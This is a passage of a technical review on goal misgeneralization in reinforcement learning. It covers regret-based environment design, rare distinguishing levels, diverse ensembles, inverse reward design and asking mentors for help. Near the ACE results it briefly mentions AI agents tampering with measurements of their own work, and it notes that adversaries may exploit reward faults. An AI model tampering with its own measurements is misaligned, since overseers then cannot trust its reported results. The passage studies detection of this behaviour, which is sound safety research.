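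It can do this only because somebody noticed the rulers and wrote about them. If everyone has overlooked a feature, no text will describe it. A language model asked to vary the yellow lines in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment might well suggest red ones, as a person would, and so miss the colour channel that yellow and red share.

Generated programs may also share conventions that nobody would mention in a description. For example, the code for a bridge is likely to put the robot at one end and the target at the other. Since OMNI-EPIC gives its language model similar earlier tasks as examples, such a convention could pass from one task to the next. This is a guess about long runs, but researchers could check it by reading the code.

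The preference for interesting tasks may also exclude variations that an agent needs to learn the right goal. Faldor and colleagues want to avoid endless tasks that an agent can learn but that mean little, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. This makes sense if the purpose is to teach new skills. But the agents in CoinRun learned the wrong goal because the coin was always in the same position, and the remedy was to move it. A judge that compares "reach the coin at the end of the level" with "reach the coin in the middle of the level" may well reject the second as a minor variation.

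Variation inside each task could make up for this. The generated code can place objects at random at the start of each episode, and Faldor and colleagues note that differences in colour between their environments are a form of domain randomization. A developer could also require every program to randomize the position, colour and size of everything in it, whether or not the variation seems interesting. This would be an easy precaution against leaving features fixed because they seem dull, though it still relies on a list of properties to randomize.

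Combining code-writing models with the novelty measure from *Enhanced POET* might work better. The language model would propose changes to the environment, including boring ones, and several agents trained from different random seeds would be run in each changed version. A change that altered how the agents ranked by performance would deserve attention even if no one could say why it mattered. The method would miss a wrong goal that all the agents shared, and running many agents in every candidate environment would take a lot of compute.

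Researchers could also measure the strength of the open-ended reply directly. They could choose a proxy that a group of agents has already learned, then have a language model write a thousand environments for the same task without mentioning the proxy in the prompts. The share of environments in which the proxy and the true goal diverge would indicate how often the model adds a feature that its user did not request. Repeating this with many familiar and obscure proxies would show how quickly that share falls as the feature becomes less likely to appear in human writing.

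## What a larger space costs: rare levels, regret estimates and rewards

A generator that can produce the missing feature still has to produce it often enough to affect training. The training algorithm then has to identify the levels where the feature matters, and the rewards in those levels have to be correct. All three requirements become harder to meet as the space grows.

### One level in a million

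Suppose a warehouse robot must not run into people, but has learned to avoid only things that move, stand upright or wear bright clothes. It will seem to have the right goal unless it meets someone who is motionless, lying down and dressed in the colour of the floor. If movement, posture and clothing each have ten equally likely settings, and only one setting of each is dangerous, uniform sampling produces a level with all three dangerous settings once in 1,000 draws on average. A batch of 256 levels then contains an average of 0.26 such levels, and about 77% of batches contain none.

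If the failure needs six such settings at once, one level in a million will have them all. That rate is a tenth of the lowest nonzero share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested. A training run like theirs, with 200 million steps and about 1.6 million fresh levels, would contain one or two of these levels on average, and about one run in five would contain none.

A new parameter makes the useful levels rarer only if the failure depends on it. Adding ten settings for floor friction makes the space ten times as large, but the dangerous combination still comes up once in 1,000 levels because it doesn't involve friction. Adding more values to a parameter that is part of the combination would make it rarer. Ten levels can show every value of six ten-valued parameters, but showing every combination takes a million. Random sampling over a large space is therefore good at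 exposing a proxy that fails when a single property changes, but poor at exposing one that fails only when several change together.

In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on unsupervised environment design, Jiang (2023) makes the two usual complaints about plain randomization. It requires arbitrary assumptions about how often each level should appear, and as the space grows, levels that are useful for learning can become "combinatorially less likely" to turn up. Jiang proposes adapting the levels to the agent, but many adaptive methods still begin with random draws. By default, the SFL algorithm plays 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each and keeps the best 1,000, so one search takes ten million steps. If one random level in 1,000 is dangerous, a search will find about five dangerous levels, but if only one in a million is, it will take about 200 searches on average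 to find one.

A space can also get larger without new features. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to a standard grid maze. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it doesn't need the key. Only a few mazes force the agent to fetch the key, and these are potentially the hardest to learn. When the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, PLR and ACCEL did much worse on test mazes that required the key. The researchers attribute this to useful mazes becoming harder to find by random generation.

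### Estimates that miss the failure

Selecting levels by regret can make up for the rarity of useful levels, but only if the algorithm can identify them when they appear. The sampled estimate in the grid-world experiments, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call "max-latest", uses the agent's highest return so far in place of the best possible return. This works if the agent occasionally does well by chance. In the corner maze, for example, the mouse has to reach the cheese only once for the algorithm to detect that the level offers a reward.

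In the world with keys and chests, a high return requires a series of correct steps. The invented figures below ignore discounting and show how the estimate can rank two levels in the wrong order. In the second level, a mouse that hoards keys is about to run out of time.

| Level | Best possible return | Highest so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
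| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second level would correct the mouse's goal, but the algorithm discards it because the mouse has never done well there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute ACCEL's failure with the sampled estimate to a similar problem. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return by luck. ACCEL's ability to edit levels appears to have worsened the problem, since biased estimates hurt ACCEL even more than PLR.

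The exact estimate avoids the problem by computing the best possible return. In these levels the mouse can open at most three chests, and there are 21,600 orders in which it could collect three keys and three chests without reaching a chest when it has no key. A program adds up the lengths of the shortest paths for each order and takes the highest return. The parameterization also allows levels with ten keys and ten chests, for which the program would have to check about 2 × 10^17 orders. A cleverer algorithm could skip most of them, but someone would have to write it for this particular game, and there may be no such program for a generated world with unfamiliar rules.

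Practical scores have a weakness when an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal. The next table compares three scores for a solvable maze with a reward of 1 and no discounting. The SFL score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

| Success rate | True regret | Max-latest estimate | SFL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 after at least one success | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
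| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like SFL, max-latest therefore misses mazes where the mouse never reaches the cheese. If the mouse succeeds 1% of the time, the max-latest estimate becomes accurate after the first success, but the chance of a success in ten attempts is only about 10%. SFL would still rank such a maze below almost any maze that the mouse solves about half the time.

Even so, SFL came out of an investigation that found the common regret estimates to be worse. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two of them in JaxNav, a simulated world where a robot navigates by laser range readings. MaxMC subtracts the robot's predictions of its return from the highest return recorded. Positive value loss averages how much better than predicted each step went, counting steps that went worse than predicted as zero. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from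 those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with p(1 − p). Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well.

They then gave the algorithm something close to true regret by using 1 − p as the score and letting it sample only solvable levels. This version matched SFL, and both outperformed all the other methods. Without the filter for solvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured impossible ones. Regret therefore seems to be a sound criterion that is hard to measure. To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 new solvable levels and reported how each agent did on the levels where it performed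 worst. This is a stricter test than an average, but the levels come from the same generator. The results also concern navigation skill, so they do not show that SFL would correct a wrong goal.

Mead and colleagues propose looking for disappointment instead of success. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), uses the agent's predictions V along its path. For a stretch of n steps it is

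highest value of (rewards so far + discounted V) at any point in the stretch − the same sum at the end of the stretch.

If the predictions are 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.3, and the agent receives no reward, the estimate without discounting is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The agent reached a promising position and then wasted it. MNA averages this quantity over different starting points and lengths. In the small mazes with keys, PLR did extremely poorly with the two older estimates, but with MNA it did better than any other existing method the researchers tried, including SFL.

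MNA still misses levels in which the agent always pursues the wrong goal. Optimistic predictions can make an impossible level look promising, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. This excludes mazes with no route to the goal, but also mazes in which a skilled mouse goes to the decoy every time. A second agent, like the antagonist in PAIRED, could show that such a maze is solvable, unless it has also learned to seek the decoy.

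### Regret that cannot fall

Accurate estimates cause a different problem when some levels contain regret that no agent could avoid. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn. One turn gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and the rewards are swapped between two levels that the agent can't tell apart. As with the two identical-looking mazes described earlier, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing at random, which leaves a regret of 1 in both levels.

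Suppose the space also contains ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of only 0.9 on each, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing the corridors, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The adversary would neglect a maze with white cheese and a reward of 0.9, even though Θ contains it and the regret estimate is perfect.

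In one experiment, an agent has to pull the correct lever out of 64. Some levels show the answer, while others hide it and multiply the reward or penalty by ten. Guessing when the answer is hidden gives an average return of about −9.7 out of a possible 10, a regret of about 19.7. Pulling the wrong lever when the answer is visible gives a regret of at most 2. PLR trained its agents almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, and they did no better than chance on levels that showed it.

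Beukman and colleagues fix this with the ReMiDi algorithm, which runs the search in rounds. After the first round, it sets aside the levels it has used, along with any that the agent could not tell apart from them. It then searches the remaining levels for high regret, and changes the agent's behaviour only in situations that the earlier levels could not have produced. In theory, this preserves the worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst regret among the remaining levels. ReMiDi agents pulled the right lever every time they could see it.

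The researchers designed these experiments to contain unavoidable regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates keep an adversary from settling on the levels with the highest true regret. Better estimates and larger spaces could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations each set of levels can produce, which is easy to compute in a small game but may be impractical elsewhere.

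### Rewards in levels that nobody checked

Training on a rare level helps only if the reward function rewards the intended behaviour there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that rewards are reliable in distinguishing levels. They note that this resembles an assumption in research on spurious correlations in supervised learning, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in these levels and encourage safe behaviour.

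In their own grid worlds the assumption is easy to satisfy, because a few lines of code define what counts as reaching the cheese. It is harder to satisfy when a language model writes a new reward for each environment, as in OMNI-EPIC, because the reward program can have the same blind spot as the levels. If the program was written as though all cheese is yellow, it might detect success by checking whether the mouse has reached something yellow. In a maze with white cheese and a yellow decoy, it would then reward the mouse for reaching the decoy, so training on that level would reinforce the mistake it should have corrected.

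High overall accuracy would not rule this out. If white cheese appears in 0.5% of levels, a program that misjudges all of those levels and no others is 99.5% accurate. Researchers can learn about wrong goals from an error rate only if they measure it separately in the unusual levels, for example by having people watch recorded episodes and judge whether the agent succeeded.

Wrong rewards also do more harm in training by regret than in ordinary training. Suppose there are 1,000 mazes with white cheese and a yellow decoy, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one. Ten of the mazes mistakenly reward the decoy instead of the cheese but look just like the others. Going to the cheese gives an average reward of 0.99 and going to the decoy gives 0.01, so a policy that maximizes the average still goes to the cheese. Minimax regret gives the ten bad mazes as much influence as the other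 990. As in the corridors, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses at random.

A practical algorithm would also prioritize the mazes with faulty rewards. Once the mouse has learned to fetch the cheese, its regret is 0 in the 990 correct mazes. If it has ever touched the decoy in the other ten, its estimated regret there is close to 1, and they move to the top of the buffer. The main advantage of regret over random sampling is that it amplifies rare levels, but this amplifies rare mistakes as well. This may help a developer who inspects the buffer, since levels with persistently high regret would be a good place to look for faulty rewards.

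### A curriculum can teach the wrong odds

Even with correct rewards, practising mostly on rare levels can mislead an agent about how common they are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have ice, which is hard to see in advance. A curriculum should include many icy roads so that the car learns to handle them. But the car may then learn to expect ice everywhere and drive slowly in good weather.

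Suppose driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a dry road and −10 on an icy one, while driving slowly always earns 0.5. If 1% of real roads are icy, driving fast earns 0.89 on average and is the better choice. If half of the training roads are icy, it earns −4.5, and the agent learns to drive slowly. The paper calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift, meaning that the curriculum changed the frequency of conditions that the agent can't observe.

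The shift does no harm when the agent can see everything that matters. A mouse that sees white cheese can go to it however often white cheese occurs. The shift could do harm when the agent can't see a trait that matters, such as a partner's honesty. If an adversary made half of all training partners deceptive, an agent might learn to ignore new partners, even though most of them would have helped it.

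One solution is to sample the hidden conditions at their real frequencies, but then the car gets very little practice on ice. The paper instead proposes SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the curriculum choose the roads and corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it works out how likely each hidden condition would be in the real world, given everything the car has observed so far. It draws a condition with those probabilities, simulates the next moment under it, and trains the car on the result. While the car has noticed nothing unusual, the simulated road is usually dry, even if the curriculum picked an icy one. Once the car begins to skid, ice is the likely explanation, so it practises on ice. In the paper's two test domains, SAMPLR trained highly robust policies, while PLR failed because of the shift.

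SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and it needs the real frequencies or estimates of them. The analysis also assumes that every condition possible in deployment has some chance of occurring in training. The correction can therefore reweight conditions that Θ includes but cannot add missing ones. A designer who adds a parameter as a precaution, without knowing whether it ever varies in reality, will also have trouble giving SAMPLR a frequency for it.

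### Better adversaries

Some of these difficulties may ease if more capable AI systems also make better adversaries, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect. The search would then improve along with the agents it has to correct. This matters because, as they note, more robust skills without a better goal could make outcomes worse.

Some evidence suggests that building levels works better than relying on random sampling to produce useful ones. Mead and colleagues trained a generator called DEGen, which builds a maze while the agent explores it. At each step it fills in only the squares that have just come into the agent's view, so it quickly receives a score for each choice. A generator that designs the entire maze in advance gets one score at the end, and the agent may never see many of the squares it filled in. In the mazes with keys, DEGen did better than all the other methods, and its advantage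 grew with maze size. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

DEGen could find a better place for the door, but it could not create new kinds of object, such as a door that opens in a different way. Better adversaries therefore help only if the space already contains levels that separate the two goals. Jiang's thesis states a similar condition, presenting these methods as a path to real-world deployment "given a sufficiently expressive design space".

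The best version of the argument seems to be that an adversary that writes code could extend the space as well as search it. Such an adversary would need limits on what it may change. If it is trained to raise estimated regret, it can succeed by finding faults in the estimate or the reward as well as faults in the agent, and a more capable adversary will probably find more of both. In the maze, ordinary code could still control the reward, as in the combination of programs and learned models described earlier. This is much harder for a goal such as giving helpful advice, because nobody can write a short program that recognizes helpful advice in every situation an adversary might invent.

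## What an agent can do when no training level separates the goals

When every level in Θ rewards the proxy goal as highly as the true one, a perfect proxy-seeker has zero regret, so training cannot rule it out. A designer who can't widen the generator can still change how the agent handles the ambiguity. The agent could keep several goals that fit its training, plan cautiously where they conflict, or ask someone which goal is intended.

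### Several goals that fit

Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the functions that do well on the training data, and deferring to humans wherever those functions disagree. One of their toy examples, an assistant that books flights for a woman called Alice, shows how this could work. The assistant scores each flight by

θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × (1 for a night flight, otherwise 0),

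and searches for weights that predict Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices and night flights but dislikes stops most. In both training lists the only nonstop flight was at night, and she took it. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, but they favour expensive night flights.

Suppose the assistant must now choose between a daytime nonstop flight that costs 4 and a nighttime one that costs 8. Alice's weights give the day flight a score of −4 and the night flight −11, while the wrong weights give them 4 and 10. An assistant that had kept both sets of weights would find that they rank the flights differently, and could ask her. This would work even if nobody had noticed beforehand that nonstop flights were always at night in training. But if Alice also cares about legroom, these three weights can't represent that, so the assistant will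 never ask about it.

Shah and colleagues warn that the approach may be too cautious if it requires unanimity, and that averaging over the functions makes the result depend heavily on the prior probabilities. The approach is also hard to compute, because a neural network has far too many well-fitting settings to list. Researchers usually train an ensemble instead, which is a handful of networks with different random starting weights. These networks often converge on similar solutions when training strongly favours one feature, so ten mice could all seek yellow things and agree on the decoy.

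### Training classifiers to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to force the ensemble apart. They assume labelled data in which two features always coincide, and unlabelled data in which they sometimes don't. In one of their datasets, every labelled photograph shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water, while some unlabelled photographs show land birds on water or waterbirds on land. One network has two outputs, called heads, and each head classifies every photograph as 0 or 1. Training repeats the following steps:

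1. Both heads learn to predict the labels of the labelled photographs.
2. For each unlabelled photograph x, ACE calculates how likely the heads are to disagree in each direction, p₁(0|x) × p₂(1|x) and p₁(1|x) × p₂(0|x). Here p₁(0|x) is the probability that the first head gives to class 0.
3. ACE selects the photographs with the highest values. The number depends on an assumed minimum for the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled photographs on which the two concepts really differ. With an assumed rate of 50% and a batch of 64, it selects 32, for example 16 in each direction.
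4. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the selected photographs. They remain free to agree on the rest.

The assumed rate starts at zero and rises gradually. If one head happens to be slightly more sensitive to the background, these steps amplify the difference until, ideally, one head classifies birds and the other classifies backgrounds. The algorithm has no information about which concept the designer wanted. A few labelled examples from the new data can identify it, or the designer can treat disagreement between the heads as a warning.

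Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, on six datasets, varying the true mix rate from 10% to 100%. With an assumed rate of 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a true rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With an assumed rate of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. The other methods also have assumptions built in. DivDis pushes the heads towards statistical independence and worked best at 50%, while D-BAT pushes them to disagree everywhere and worked best at 100%.

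They also used the original version of the bird dataset, in which some labelled photographs already break the correlation.

| Method | Accuracy on birds (%) | Accuracy on backgrounds (%) | Accuracy on birds in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, assumed rate 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
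| ACE, assumed rate 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs. ACE is clearly better on backgrounds, which matters here because a warning system needs a head that has learned the other concept.

In a test closer to AI oversight, the task was to tell real successes from cases in which an AI agent had tampered with the measurements of its own work. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one dataset and was further behind on the other. Unlike ACE, the existing method uses the untrusted measurements.

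For the mouse, ACE would need unlabelled pictures of deployment mazes, including some with white cheese. The designer wouldn't have to mention colour or supply rewards for those mazes, so this requires less from the designer than adding a parameter does. But if only 5 of 1,000 pictures contain white cheese, an assumed rate of 10% makes the heads disagree on 100 pictures, at least 95 of which don't separate the two goals. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features. They propose raising the assumed rate until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse, but they used the true rates to decide what counts as noticeable.

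Unlabelled data can't help with a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the pandemic in the scheduling assistant example. All the experiments used classifiers with two heads. If colour, shape and position all fit the training data, two heads may leave some of them mixed together. None of the experiments showed that the method works for an agent's goals.

### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the value her function gives lava is arbitrary. The paper proposes that the robot treat her function as evidence of what she wants in the environments she had in mind, rather than as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

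The reward for a route is w · φ, where φ counts the cells of each terrain on the route and w gives each terrain a weight. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w* the weights she really wants and M̃ the training environment. The researchers assume that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count when the robot follows w̃ in M̃, and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible w*. M̃ has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 and the weight on lava does not affect the calculation. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was before it received the reward function.

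This uncertainty has to affect the plan. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the reward and each dirt cell subtracts 1. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses nine dirt cells. The written function gives lava a weight of 0, and the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 11 |
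| 0 | 16 | 11 |
| +10 | 26 | 11 |
| Average | 16 | 11 |
| Worst case | 6 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes average reward takes the short route, as it would with no uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximize worst-case reward, which favours the detour. They point out that the same rule would keep it away from an unfamiliar terrain that was really a pot of gold.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Its robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the written reward literally. In one variant, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target. A mouse with this caution would look for yellow cheese and avoid both white cheese and yellow decoys, but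 this helps only if the maze contains yellow cheese.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the engineer fitted her reward directly to those numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the engineer wrote her reward for those labels. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and estimate how uncertain that sum was. So the robot can be cautious about a terrain that nobody named, at least when its observations distinguish that terrain and the written reward is a simple function of them.

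The true reward must also be close to one of the robot's candidate rewards. Here the candidates were all weighted sums, which would probably fail if, for example, the terrain came as raw colour values. The method also requires planning for candidate rewards, but the mouse's network goes straight from observations to moves, so the method doesn't apply to it without further work.

### Asking an expert

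Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be more useful than caution alone. For cases in which every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to an experiment with such questions in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, which supplied one move per request. The researchers measured the first agent's reliance on the expert as the percentage of time steps on which it asked for help.

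The simplest rule was to ask for help when the agent's probabilities for its next move showed unusual uncertainty. This improved on no help, even with few requests, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Another rule, which did better, used a separate network to score how unusual the picture, or the agent's internal representation of it, looked compared with training. However, asking at random moments clearly beat the rules based on uncertainty and roughly matched those based on unusual observations, probably because some random requests come early, before the agent has gone wrong.

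To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do.

| What the controller received | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

Both did far better than any of the other rules. The first controller asked for help when a coin appeared. The second tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay, and seemed to have no information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin at all, which is plausible because running to the wall had always been enough. This is also a problem for the remedy, because a fixed feature can leave an agent with the wrong goal and without the information it would need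 to notice the problem.

A successor paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), extends the test to 19 environments and lets the agent take control back from the expert. Each step under the expert's control reduces the return by α times the expert's average reward per step, with α between 0 and 1. If the expert collects a total reward of 10 over 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help subtracts 0.05, so handing over the whole task leaves a net return of about 5. The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policies.

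The expert is unavailable during training, so Danesh and colleagues choose among policies by pairing a deliberately undertrained agent with the normal agent, which acts as the expert, on the training tasks. This worked well in their experiments, but it probably can't prepare an agent for a feature that stays fixed throughout training. The undertrained agent fails because it lacks skill, and no training task shows a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal.

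Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, begin with an agent choosing between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which on its own without risking permanently low reward. They prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent with a mentor who demonstrates the right action on request can make both its average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of requests shrink towards zero over time.

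The proof requires a measure of distance under which the mentor's action in one situation is a good guide to what to do in nearby ones. The agent asks the mentor for help when it is far from any familiar situation. If a maze with white cheese and a yellow decoy counts as close to the mazes it knows, it won't ask, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Learning can also be very slow. For situations described by n dimensions, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring other factors, halving the bound on average loss takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

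The mentor in this model always answers before the agent acts, as the expert in CoinRun does. A scheduling assistant can come close to that, because waiting an hour for a reply does little harm. A car that first detects something odd when it is already skidding has no time to ask, and stopping may be as dangerous as continuing. Plaut and colleagues have in mind settings where a person is already prepared to take over, such as a backup driver or a doctor who oversees a surgical robot. That supervisor may also notice what the agent has missed, but someone has to pay them to watch even when nothing goes wrong.
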